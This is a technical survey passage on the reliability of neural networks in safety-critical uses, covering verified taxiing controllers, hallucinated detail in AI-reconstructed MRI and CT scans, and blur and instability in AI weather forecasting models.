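Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) applied this idea to taxiing in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They treated each estimate as the true state plus a bounded error, and calculated whether any sequence of such errors could drive the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. The calculation covers a grid of positions and headings and takes at most two seconds. They took the bounds from the network's errors on X-Plane images. For an aircraft starting on the centreline, they could verify safety with bounds wide enough to include 99.68% of the test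 errors.

This guarantee covers every sequence of errors within the bounds, whether or not frames are independent. The steering formula returns the aircraft to the centreline with hardly any overshoot, so a constant error at the limit pushes the aircraft about as far as any other sequence could. Persistent light or dirt can cause such an error.

But the guarantee no longer applies once an error exceeds the bounds, as 0.32% of the test errors did. If frames were independent, only 73% of runs of 100 frames would stay within the bounds. An analyst can always choose bounds large enough to contain every error in operation, as Lin and colleagues note, but nobody knows those errors in advance, and the proof eventually fails as the bounds widen. Watson and colleagues add that a contract does not measure the risk when the network violates it.

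The method can still help engineers choose a controller. When the bounds covered 99.7% of test errors, the original steering formula was unsafe, but other pairs of coefficients were safe. If the controller reacts too strongly to the position estimate, it overcorrects and steers the aircraft off the runway. If it reacts too strongly to the heading estimate, the aircraft can drift off course while appearing to be aligned.

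In a second case, Lin and colleagues studied a simulated lunar rover that estimates its movement from camera images. In the dark, the bound on its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until the rover switches on its headlights. For each starting state, they compared their worst-case calculation with 10,000 simulated drives that had random errors. The random drives missed many of the unsafe starting states. The calculation also showed how long the rover could safely drive without lights to save energy.

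### Tests on real vehicles

None of these TaxiNet studies reports a test in which the network steered a real aircraft. Katz et al. and Lin et al. used simulator images. Păsăreanu et al. used Boeing's images with a simplified model of the aircraft's motion, and left validation through hardware simulations to future work. Both braking studies also used simulated scenes, and neither analysed a network from a driver-assistance product.

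Tests on real vehicles matter because a verified controller can still crash. The small racing car did so among reflective walls, even though its laser sensor was much simpler to model than a camera. Akinwande and colleagues suggest training world models on real camera data as a next step. Engineers could then measure how closely the model matches the camera they intend to use, but they would still have no proof that it reproduces every image the camera can take.

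## Explaining false detail in reconstructed medical scans

A reconstruction network turns a scanner's raw measurements into the image that a doctor examines, whereas the camera networks in the last section turn an image into a few numbers. The danger is that a reconstruction network adds false details or removes real ones. In one respect, reconstruction networks are easier to analyse than camera networks, because an equation from physics describes the scanner.

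### From incomplete measurements to a picture

Each MRI measurement records how strongly the image contains one particular wave pattern, from broad waves to very fine ones. If the scanner measures every pattern, a fixed formula, the inverse Fourier transform, recovers the image. Scans are slow, though, so manufacturers speed them up by skipping some patterns. CT scanners take X-ray views from many angles, and fewer views mean less radiation. Both kinds of scan fit the equation

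y = Ax + noise,

where x is the list of pixel values, y the list of measurements and A the matrix that describes the scanner.

When a scanner skips measurements, different images can produce the same data. For example, a row of four pixels can be described by four wave patterns, the finest of which is light, dark, light, dark. If the scanner skips that pattern, a plain row (1, 1, 1, 1) and a striped row (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) produce identical measurements. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives a realistic case, an image of 256 × 256 pixels, which has 65,536 unknowns. A scan that takes a quarter of the measurements leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing the data. The set of all such changes is called the kernel of the measurement matrix A.

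Choosing between the candidates therefore requires a criterion beyond the data. Total-variation minimisation, a classical method, selects the image with the least variation in brightness among those that fit the measurements. For the four pixels, it always returns the plain row, so it never adds false stripes but misses any real ones.

A network learns its preferences from earlier scans. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, describe the common designs. The simplest applies a standard formula to the incomplete data and passes the resulting flawed image through a network that cleans it up. An iterative design alternates this cleaning with a correction,

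x − λAᵀ(Ax − y),

which simulates a scan of the current image and moves the image towards agreement with the real measurements. (For MRI data, which are complex numbers, Aᵀ also involves a change of sign in the imaginary parts.)

Products of this kind are in clinical use. Siemens Healthineers sells Deep Resolve for its MRI scanners. Behl's *Deep Resolve*, a company document, lists the component Deep Resolve Boost among its AI reconstruction technologies. UCLA Health reports that waiting times fell to about a quarter of the usual length at clinics that had introduced the AI protocols. SubtleMR, another commercial product, works on finished images from any maker's scanner, so it cannot check its output against the raw measurements. Bash, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested it at several centres in *Deep Learning Enables 60% Accelerated Volumetric Brain MRI While Preserving Quantitative Performance*.

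### The experiments that started the dispute

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested six research networks in three ways. The first test searched for a tiny change to the image or the measurements that would alter the reconstruction the most. The second added small playing-card symbols and letters to the images and checked whether they survived reconstruction. The third gave the networks more measurements than they had received in training. A dash means that the paper reports no result.

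| Network and scan | Tiny change | Added symbols | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI (33% of measurements) | false structures | kept | better |
| AUTOMAP, MRI (60%) | image badly deformed | kept | not possible |
| MRI-VN (15%) | false structures | partly lost | no better |
| DAGAN, MRI (20%) | – | badly blurred | worse |
| Med 50, CT (50 views) | clear artefacts | – | worse |
| Ell 50, CT (50 views) | – | lost completely | worse |

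The smallest changes were in a sense the most dangerous. With Deep MRI, the smallest change was invisible to the eye but produced wrong structures that looked anatomically possible, whereas a doctor would immediately reject the image produced by the largest change. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol in a brain image faded and eventually disappeared as the change grew.

The result for extra measurements is understandable, because each network had learned to remove the artefacts of one sampling pattern, and a different pattern leaves different artefacts. It is also not very surprising that Ell 50 lost the symbols, since its training images contained only ellipses.

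Antun and colleagues gave the same altered data to classical methods, which still produced good images, so the data still contained the necessary information. This result does not establish that the classical methods are robust, because each change was tailored to a neural network.

### Newer tests

False details also appear without any deliberate search. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, run by Facebook and New York University, teams reconstructed brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the measurements, and radiologists judged the results. Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* reproduces some of the findings. One network added a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the scan. That image scored 0.964 out of 1 for structural similarity to the full scan. Another network added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and some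 turned an abnormality into normal-looking anatomy.

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) repeated the search for harmful changes on two widely used designs, the U-Net and the end-to-end VarNet, using fastMRI brain and knee scans. Small changes that resembled random noise easily produced false details in both, so the problem persisted after the networks of 2019. The usual image quality scores did not reliably detect these false details.

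*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical comparison by Hakim and colleagues of standard scans with faster ones that used the product Deep Resolve Boost. The faster scans had equal or better image quality in 95.7% of the sequences, but 84.8% of the faster sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, these were in the temporal lobes and could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there.

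The 84.8% may include harmless or obvious artefacts, so it is not a rate of invented lesions. The comparison also changed both the scan and the reconstruction, so it does not isolate the network's contribution. But it does show that a reader's overall impression of quality is weak evidence of whether an image contains false detail. This matters for reassuring results such as those in *Deep learning MRI halves time while preserving quality*, which describes a comparison in which scan time fell by 51.6%. Blinded readers rated the images as comparable to conventional ones, but agreed poorly with one another.

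### Why accuracy can force instability

Take two scans, x and x′, that are a distance D apart, and suppose that their measurements are only d apart. (The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.) A reconstruction method recovers both within an error e. Each output is then at most e from the scan it should match, so the two outputs are at least D − 2e apart. The inputs were d apart. The method's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, therefore satisfies

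L ≥ (D − 2e)/d.

The plain and striped rows are exactly 1 apart. Suppose the scanner does record the stripe pattern, but at a hundredth of its proper strength, so that the measurements differ by 0.01. A network that recovers both rows within 0.1 must have

L ≥ (1 − 0.2)/0.01 = 80.

A measurement error of 0.01 can then change the picture by 0.8, which is most of the difference between stripes and no stripes.

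The derivation uses nothing about the network except its accuracy on these two scans. More training data, a larger network or a different training rule cannot get round it, and nor can a classical method. The only escape is to be less accurate on one of the scans. Solving for e gives

e ≥ (D − Ld)/2,

so a network with L = 10 must be wrong by at least 0.45 on one of the two rows. It might return faint stripes for both, or it might return the same row every time and be right for one patient and wrong for the other.

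This fits the results of Antun and colleagues, who noticed that networks that did very well on one of the first two tests tended to do very badly on the other. For example, Deep MRI and AUTOMAP kept the added symbols but were highly sensitive to tiny changes. The bound makes such a trade-off likely, but it can't fully explain the results for these six networks, because they also differed in their training images and sampling patterns.

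### Stable networks can invent detail too

It would be natural to conclude that a stable network is a safe one. Gottschling and colleagues prove that it is not. Suppose that a network with Lipschitz constant L recovers a scan with a certain detail to within δ, and that the detail changes the measurements by at most δ. If the network now receives a scan without the detail, plus noise of at most δ, its input is within 2δ of what it received before. Its output can therefore be at most

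(1 + 2L)δ

from the image with the detail. With L = 10 and δ = 0.01 this is 0.21. A network that reproduces the striped row that well will return something within 0.21 of the striped row when the true row is plain. It is wrong by at least 0.79, and it is perfectly stable.

Gottschling and colleagues showed how a network can add false detail by training one to recover a brain image from 20% of the full set of measurements. They had added a Mickey Mouse figure and a thumb to the image. They designed the figure to lie in the kernel of the measurement operator, so it did not affect the data, whereas the thumb clearly did. When the network then reconstructed the brain without either detail, it added the figure and left out the thumb. In the same way, a network trained on images containing a small tumour that the scan barely registers could add that tumour to images of patients who don't have it.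 If a patient had such a tumour but the training images did not, the network would erase it.

Two further theorems are weaker than their summaries suggest. According to the first, a network with small errors on its training set will hallucinate with high probability on infinitely many larger collections of images. But the proof constructs those collections, and the theorem does not establish that images of human brains form one of them. According to the second, instability and hallucination "are not rare events". For general random noise, it proves only that their probability is above zero, which would be true even if they occurred once in a billion scans. It proves a high probability for noise whose average is slightly off zero in an unfavourable direction. In one of the accompanying experiments, however, ordinary noise with an average of zero made a network remove a real feature from an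 image.

Iagaru and colleagues turn the argument into a quantity that a hospital physicist could calculate. For a given set of measurements, they consider all realistic images that match the data within the noise. The largest distance between any two of these images is the diameter of the set. If the diameter is 1, every method that returns a single image is wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of the candidates. This minimum error depends on the scanner, the noise and the range of possible patients.

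The same calculation also limits the size of false details. If a method always returns a realistic image that matches the data, its output and the true image both belong to this set, so no false detail can be larger than the set's diameter. If the noise is at most ε, the output and the true image each match the data to within ε, so a false detail can change the measurements by at most 2ε. Simulating a scan of the finished image and comparing it with the raw data will therefore expose false details that change the measurements by more than this, but not those that barely change them, such as the Mickey Mouse example.

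### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

By a standard theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. So if a stable and accurate method exists for reconstructing a scan, a network that imitates it also exists. In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021) show that it may nevertheless be impossible to find that network by training.

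Their theorem concerns classical reconstruction problems, such as finding the image with the smallest sum of absolute values that fits the data. For any whole number K from 3 upwards, there is a collection of such problems, all well behaved by the usual measures, for which suitable networks exist but:

- no training algorithm can produce a network that is correct to K digits, even with a success rate only slightly above one half;
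- an algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but may need any amount of training data;
- an algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a fixed amount of data.

The difficulty is that computers work with rounded numbers. As a simplified example, suppose we want the p and q that minimize |p| + |q| subject to ap + bq = 1, where a and b are both very close to 1. The answer is about (1, 0) if a is larger and about (0, 1) if b is larger. For each case, there is a trivial network that returns the right answer. But if a and b agree in every digit the algorithm has read so far, it cannot determine which is larger. It can guess and be right half the time, but any answer it gives is at least about 0.7 away from one of the two solutions.

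Colbrook's lecture includes a numerical test of the theorem on small problems with 20 unknowns and 8,000 training samples. For a collection built with K = 3, two kinds of network had errors of 0.0026 and 0.0030. Neither reached the target of 0.001, and more precise input data did not help.

This problem is less pressing for scans than the kernel, because the theorem concerns specially constructed problems and a radiologist does not need six correct digits. In practice, the theorem is useful for rebutting the argument that a safe network must be obtainable because one exists.

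Colbrook and colleagues also prove that networks called FIRENETs, whose weights come from a classical algorithm, are both stable and accurate under two conditions. A limited number of wavelets (small localised waves) at each scale must describe the image almost entirely, and the sampling pattern must not give nearly the same measurements for two such images that differ substantially. The second condition rules out the problematic pairs, so the bound is no longer restrictive. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) likewise treats the existence of a computable, stable network as dependent on conditions like these.

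### The reply from Genzel, Macdonald and März

Genzel and colleagues objected that Antun and colleagues had searched for harmful changes only against networks. They trained more than 25 networks and ran the same search against total-variation minimisation, which required differentiating through the whole classical algorithm. For each noise level η, they looked for the measurement error of size at most η that degraded the reconstruction most.

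In every setting tested, the networks were at least as robust as the classical method, total variation. One test used real knee images from fastMRI and simulated about 17% of the full number of measurements. In this test, the networks had smaller errors than total variation, with or without noise. They did better still against random noise, and both types of method suffered much more from worst-case errors than from random ones.

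One explanation for some of the earlier failures is that the networks were trained on noise-free measurements. A network trained that way on handwritten digits failed abruptly when worst-case noise reached about 15% of the signal, while the same design trained with added noise did not. Real data sets can have the same flaw without anyone noticing. Researchers usually take a full scan, compute the "true" image from it and then delete some of the measurements. The remaining measurements match that image exactly because it contains the same noise, so the training data never includes a mismatch between the two.

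Genzel and colleagues also checked whether the networks had caused the artefacts that did appear. On simulated images of ellipses, strong worst-case noise made a network's reconstruction include extra ellipses. Total-variation minimisation produced the same extra ellipses from the same data. The search for worst-case noise had in effect added ellipses to the measurements, and both methods reconstructed them.

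In the knee images, strong worst-case noise caused total variation to produce a blurred reconstruction that resembled an oil painting. The networks kept the image sharp and the central region mostly intact, but added tiny false vessels in the surrounding fat. The knee results are less reassuring, even though the total errors may be similar, because a doctor can see that a blurred image is unreliable but cannot see that a sharp vessel is false.

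### Which premises decide

The two sides contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Genzel and colleagues explicitly do not claim that every network is stable. The bound applies to a network if it recovers two realistic scans that differ in a way that matters but have nearly the same measurements, so it does not show that every network is unstable.

Training with noise affects the last of these conditions. It makes a network less sensitive to differences smaller than the noise, and therefore more stable but less accurate on such pairs. Gottschling and colleagues show this trade-off with three copies of an iterative network, in an experiment based on one by Genzel and colleagues. The copy trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the copy trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional,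 noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. Networks can be very robust relative to the noise when there is a lot of it, but they do not appear able to achieve high accuracy even when there is very little.

Iagaru and colleagues point out that adding noise does not eliminate hallucination. If two images cannot be told apart from the data, a stable network will produce the same reconstruction for both.

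The way one measures error matters as well. Genzel and colleagues mainly report the error over the whole image relative to the size of the image. Consider a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels in one of their 320 × 320 knee images, and suppose it differs from its surroundings by half the typical brightness. Erasing it completely adds an error of

√(100 × 0.5²)/√(320²) = 5/320,

or 1.6%. A method could lose every such lesion and still look good on an error curve. The comparison by Genzel and colleagues is good evidence that networks do not magnify noise more than a classical method does, and much weaker evidence about small details.

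### Choosing a scan protocol

Whether two different patients can produce nearly the same data depends on the scan, so the choice of measurements deserves at least as much attention as the choice of network. In the four-pixel example, no change to the network can lower the bound on L, but recording the stripes at half strength instead of a hundredth raises d from 0.01 to 0.5 and lowers the bound from 80 to 1.6.

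To check the fast protocol, a hospital could choose the smallest abnormality that the examination has to show and add it to or remove it from a library of full scans. It would then simulate the protocol on both versions of each scan and compare the difference in the measurements with the scanner's noise. If the difference is within 2ε, some noise could make the two versions produce the same data, so no reconstruction method could reliably tell them apart. In that case, the protocol needs more measurements, a different sampling pattern or a second type of image. Other images from the same examination exposed the false lesions in the two patients.

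The network can still fail even when the difference is well above the noise, so it needs its own tests. These should score the region around the abnormality, not the whole image, and they need to be repeated whenever the sampling pattern changes, even if the new protocol collects more data.

Iagaru and colleagues automate much of the search by looking through a library for realistic images that match the same measurements. The diameter they obtain may be too small but not too large, because the library may not contain the pair of images that differ most. A large diameter is a good reason to reject a fast protocol for that purpose, but a small one is reassuring only to the extent that the library resembles the patients who will be scanned. Rare diseases are the most likely to be missing from it.

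## Explaining blur and instability in AI weather forecasts

Neural weather models lose real atmospheric detail more often than they add false detail, which is a risk with networks that reconstruct medical images. Each forecast also becomes the input for the next one, so small errors can grow.

### Models in service

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside a physics-based model, the IFS. The single-forecast version of AIFS became operational at the end of February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). The ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather, followed on 1 July. Second versions of both went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). When the AI ensemble started, its grid spacing was 31 kilometres, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics-based ensemble, which ECMWF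 still considers indispensable for fine detail.

Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), has run its AICON model in full operation since 2 March 2026. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) states that the service bases its weather warnings partly on the model's forecasts. In the United States, NOAA has three operational models: AIGFS, the ensemble AIGEFS, and HGEFS, which combines AI with physics-based forecasts. NOAA made AIGFS by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). In Britain, by contrast, physics-based models still underpin the Met Office's forecasts and severe weather warnings while its scientists try out Google's WeatherNext 3, according to the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* (November 2026).

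Most published tests of blur and instability used four other models: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FourCastNet and Aurora. ECMWF ran these as experiments and stopped in 2026, so a fault found in them may not exist in the models now in service.

AICON receives the state of the atmosphere now and three hours ago, and returns the state three hours ahead. It then treats its own output as the current state and repeats the calculation, 60 times for a forecast of 180 hours. In the closed loops of earlier sections, a network acted on a plant. Here the network replaces the plant:

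x(n+1) = Φ(x(n)),

where x holds everything the network needs to take the next step.

### Why squared error rewards blur

AICON's training minimises the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Suppose that the weather now is equally compatible with two futures, in which the wind in a town is either 10 or 30 metres per second. A forecast of y then has an expected squared error of

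½(y − 10)² + ½(y − 30)² = (y − 20)² + 100.

The best forecast under squared error is 20, a wind speed that will not occur. A forecast of 30 would be exactly right half the time, but its expected squared error is 200 instead of 100. With any number of possible futures, the best forecast by this measure is their average.

Averaging possible weather maps removes small features first. Suppose a pattern of waves could end up 100 kilometres east or west of its expected position. The average of the two possibilities is the same pattern with its height multiplied by cos(2π × 100/L), where L is the wavelength in kilometres. This factor is 0.99 for a wavelength of 4,000 kilometres but zero for 400 kilometres, because the crests of one pattern then coincide with the troughs of the other. Positions are less certain in longer forecasts, so a network trained on them should lose larger features as well.

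Göcke and colleagues tested this on a coarser version of AICON. They first trained a network on single three-hour steps, then trained it further on 24-hour forecasts made of eight steps. In June 2025, the further-trained network had smaller errors than DWD's physics-based model ICON for most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics, but it had lost detail at scales below 1,000 kilometres. Both stages used the same network design, data and error measure, so the longer horizon is the likely cause. To keep the detail, DWD trained the operational version on three-hour steps only. That version beats ICON on most surface variables in the first few days, but is worse for surface pressure after about the second day.

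The loss of detail is widespread. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compared ten AI models on 30 starting dates and found too little fine detail in all those trained on squared error. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig measured the wind energy in weather features of different sizes. FourCastNet's winds were too weak in features as large as 2,000 kilometres, and those of most other models became too weak between 1,000 and 500 kilometres. Most of the AI models had a grid spacing of about 28 kilometres, but their forecasts were roughly as smooth as those of ICON with a spacing of 80 kilometres.

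### Scoring a whole ensemble

If averaging causes the blur, a different score should remove it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between an ensemble's members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random, and lower scores are better. In the wind example, if every member predicts 20, the score is 10 − 0 = 10. If half the members predict 10 and half predict 30, both average distances are 10, so the score is 10 − 5 = 5. Each member can therefore predict one realistic future without a penalty.

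ECMWF trains its AI ensemble with a score of this kind. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran 50-member forecasts with four ensemble models. Three, including the first version of ECMWF's, had realistic amounts of wind energy at each scale. ECMWF's model and Google's GenCast even accumulated energy at the finest scales, the opposite of blur. The fourth, a hybrid of physics and AI called NeuralGCM, had too little energy at intermediate scales.

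A single forecast can also be sharper if the model is trained with a loss that does not reward smoothing. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) fine-tuned a model with a modified loss, and one version remained realistic at scales down to about 160 kilometres in long forecasts. Another was realistic only down to about 450 kilometres because it produced too much fine-scale noise.

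Blur therefore comes more from the choice of training target than from a limit of neural networks. Single forecasts from models trained on squared error are still blurry in 2026, and AICON's rainfall maps are smoother than satellite-based ones even though AICON was not trained on longer forecasts. The individual members of newer ensembles are largely free of blur.

### Why fine detail may be learned last

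A second explanation of blur concerns the order in which a network learns. Let e be the list of its errors on the training data, and let M be the Jacobian of its outputs with respect to its weights. For a loss of ½|e|², a small step of gradient descent changes the weights by −ηMᵀe, where η is the learning rate. This changes the outputs, and so the errors, by −ηMMᵀe. Writing K for MMᵀ and treating the steps as continuous gives

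de/dt = −ηKe.

In a very wide network near the start of training, each weight hardly moves, so K stays almost constant. The error then splits into separate patterns, each with its own number λ, and each pattern shrinks as

exp(−ηλt).

Spectral bias, the preference for broad patterns, arises because fine detail tends to have a small λ, as an example with two similar inputs shows. Suppose that K has 0.505 on its diagonal and 0.495 elsewhere, so correcting the output for one input changes the output for the other almost as much. If both outputs are too high by 1, then Ke = (1, 1) and λ is 1. If one is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the corrections nearly cancel, so Ke = (0.01, −0.01) and λ is 0.01. When ηt reaches 10, the shared error has shrunk to e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%, of its starting size, while e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of the difference between the two remains. Shrinking the difference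 by the same factor takes 100 times as long.

Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, give a related derivation for a network with one input and one hidden layer of smooth activations. The part of the gradient that comes from waves of wavenumber k (the number of waves in a fixed distance) is roughly proportional to

A(k) exp(−πk/(2|w|)),

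where A(k) is the size of the remaining error at that wavenumber and w is a weight in the hidden layer. With w = 1, the exponential factor is about 1.4 million times smaller at k = 10 than at k = 1. Fine waves in the atmosphere also carry little energy, so A(k) is small from the start. Both factors weaken the signal that would teach the network fine detail.

### Does the wide-network theory apply?

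The theory may not apply to operational forecasts, because no weather service uses a very wide network of the kind it describes. AICON passes information between points on a grid through 16 attention layers, and about three-quarters of its adjustable parameters belong to individual grid points or the connections between them. Changing one of these parameters can affect one place much more than others, so the forecasts for neighbouring places need not change together as they do in the example.

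The objection rules out the exponential formula, but the equation behind it, de/dt = −ηKe, still holds for a network of any width trained by small steps of plain gradient descent on squared error. Width is needed only to keep K constant. In a network of ordinary width, K changes during training, and the network may speed up on patterns it learned slowly at first, so values of λ from the start of training cannot predict how much detail the finished model will lack. An engineer could recalculate K on a sample of data at several points during training and check whether the patterns learned slowly are the ones missing from the forecasts.

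The theory of spectral bias also may not apply directly to forecast maps. Under this theory, a network is slow to learn outputs that change sharply when the input changes slightly. A weather model's input is the whole atmosphere, and a fine pattern on the output map does not necessarily change sharply with that input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues find that several large models have too little or too much energy at fine scales from the first forecast step. This is consistent with spectral bias, but averaging would also cause a loss of detail at the first step, because small features are partly unpredictable even six hours ahead.

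DWD's experiment favours averaging as the explanation for blur. If slow learning were the main cause, further training should have added detail, but training on longer forecasts removed it. Spectral bias may still contribute, especially in models whose training ended early.

### How errors grow in the loop

Let J be the Jacobian of one forecast step. A small error e in the state becomes about Je after one step, and each later step multiplies it by the Jacobian at the state the forecast has reached. If the error grows by 1% per six-hour step, after ten days it is

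1.01⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5

times its original size. After 1,000 steps, or 250 days, it would be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 times as large. A test over ten days would hardly reveal such a fault.

Errors grow even in a sound model, because weather is chaotic. Selz and Craig give a doubling time of about one day for ordinary forecast uncertainty, measured as the variance of the wind. This corresponds to wind errors growing by about 9% every six hours, much faster than in the example. In a sound model, the growth stops once two forecasts differ as much as the weather on two unrelated days. A model is unstable if its state leaves the range of possible weather. The Jacobian shows how fast a small error starts to grow, but not whether the growth will stop.

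A model can also drift without magnifying its errors. If each step makes the air 0.01 degrees too warm and nothing corrects the error, the forecast is 10 degrees too warm after 1,000 steps. If each step instead keeps only 90% of the previous error, the total error levels off at 0.1 degrees.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found both kinds of failure. FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps blew up. Pangu-Weather with steps of 6 or 24 hours and the second version of FourCastNet kept producing plausible maps, but their ten-year averages were wrong. Pangu-Weather, for example, predicted strong average winds high above the equator, where the observed average is close to zero.

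### A remedy and what it says about the cause

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call spectral bias the universal cause of these failures. In their account, the error at fine scales feeds into the larger ones, because winds of different scales interact. Their remedy, FouRKS, has three parts:

- a penalty during training if the fine waves have the wrong strength;
- a Runge-Kutta integrator, a standard numerical method that calls the network four times per step and combines the results;
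- a correction during the forecast, which readjusts the network's last two layers every two days so that the fine waves keep their usual strength.

They tested the parts on an idealised two-layer model of the jet stream, using a small network trained on eight simulations of 1,500 days each.

| Parts used | Fine detail | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | missing from the first step | unphysical after 100 days |
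| Integrator | smallest scales still missing | better for about 30 days, unphysical by day 60 |
| Penalty | correct after one step | errors grow faster than with no parts |
| Integrator and penalty | improved | stable for about 30 days, unphysical by about day 60 |
| All three | correct after 200 days | realistic averages over 300,000 days |

The full method also ran for ten years on real weather data reduced to three variables and a two-degree grid. These long runs are strong evidence of stability, but they do not prove it as a Lyapunov function would.

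The table gives weaker support to the claim about the cause. The penalty alone made the errors grow faster, although restoring detail at each step should have helped if its absence were enough to explain the instability. The runs became stable only when a correction kept acting during the forecast. This suggests that the fine scales matter to stability, but that their accuracy after one step does not determine it. GraphCast is another exception because its fine-scale error stayed constant, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not explain its instability.

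The penalty's success also does not show that spectral bias caused the missing detail. The penalty compares only the strength of the waves, not their position, so a network can satisfy it with a sharp wave in the wrong place. This also removes much of the reward for averaging, which is another possible cause of the missing detail.

Current models can forecast much further ahead. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental forecasts for up to six weeks ahead. The model takes 24-hour steps to limit the build-up of errors, so six weeks require 42 steps instead of 168 six-hour steps. (ECMWF gives the larger number as around 240, but that many six-hour steps would cover 60 days.) If errors grew by 1% per step in both cases, they would grow 1.5-fold over 42 steps and 5.3-fold over 168, although a longer step may also magnify errors more. From the second week to the sixth,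 the forecasts are as skilful as those of the physics-based ensemble, and their systematic errors are markedly smaller.

A stable forecast can still have local errors. At long lead times, AICON produces unrealistically heavy rain at the same few grid points along coasts. The model does not feed its rainfall back into the next step, so the rain cannot amplify itself directly.

### The missing butterfly effect

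In physics-based models, a tiny disturbance grows much faster than an ordinary forecast error. It spreads from thunderstorms to larger weather systems, and after about two weeks even the largest patterns are unpredictable, however small the disturbance was. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. In 2023, Selz and Craig reported in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* that an AI model completely failed to reproduce it.

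In a 2026 test, researchers started six AI models and ICON from the same day in June 2021. Each model made five forecasts, whose starting states differed by 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. In the highest-resolution version of ICON, the variance between the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth. GraphCast, FourCastNet, NeuralGCM and GenCast showed some fast growth, but it did not track rainfall as it should. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, this growth came from rounding errors, since it vanished when the researchers ran the models on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

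If smaller errors don't grow faster than larger ones, a model appears able to predict arbitrarily far ahead, given small enough starting errors. If the error variance doubles every day regardless of its size, making the starting errors ten times smaller makes the variance 100 times smaller, which always adds log₂(100), or 6.6, days. In ICON, the predictable range instead levelled off at 12 to 13 days. An engineer who relied on Pangu-Weather to decide whether to buy better observations would overestimate their benefit.

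In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that omit small, fast processes. They trained networks of identical design on different parts of the data from a standard set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. A network trained on all the variables at every time step had rapid error growth much like the real system's, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, at which tiny errors grew fast.

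Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that averaging is not the main cause, since all the networks in the first experiment used squared error. That experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations, because a network given every variable has only one possible future to predict, which leaves nothing to average. GenCast is better evidence, because its forecasts are fairly sharp but it still lacks the effect. The one-hour version of Pangu-Weather is also an imperfect test. It takes 24 times as many steps and generates more variation at the finest scales than the real data contain.

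Chen and colleagues report that the newer ensemble models still lack the rapid early growth, but their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM. The other three models, including ECMWF's, and the physics-based ensemble all started with so much small-scale variation that it had no room to grow. It is therefore still unclear whether the AI ensemble in service lacks this growth.

The fault probably matters little for daily forecasts, because real starting errors are about 1,000 times larger than those in the 2026 test, and errors of that size grow realistically in the AI models. Selz and Craig name possible exceptions in which small-scale errors may spread unusually quickly, such as large thunderstorm systems over North America and tropical cyclones that move into the middle latitudes.

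### Storms beyond the training data

Warnings matter most for extreme weather, but the training data contain few or no examples of it. Averaging weakens rare extremes even when the data include them. If a situation leads to winds of 40 metres per second nine times out of ten and 80 once, the best forecast under squared error is 44. An ensemble can avoid this by including some members that predict 80. But if the data contain no such storm, the training loss does not directly constrain what the network predicts for one, whichever score the loss uses.

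In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, then tested it on storms of category 5, the strongest. Its ordinary forecasts remained about as good as before, but it could not forecast these storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill there, so it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

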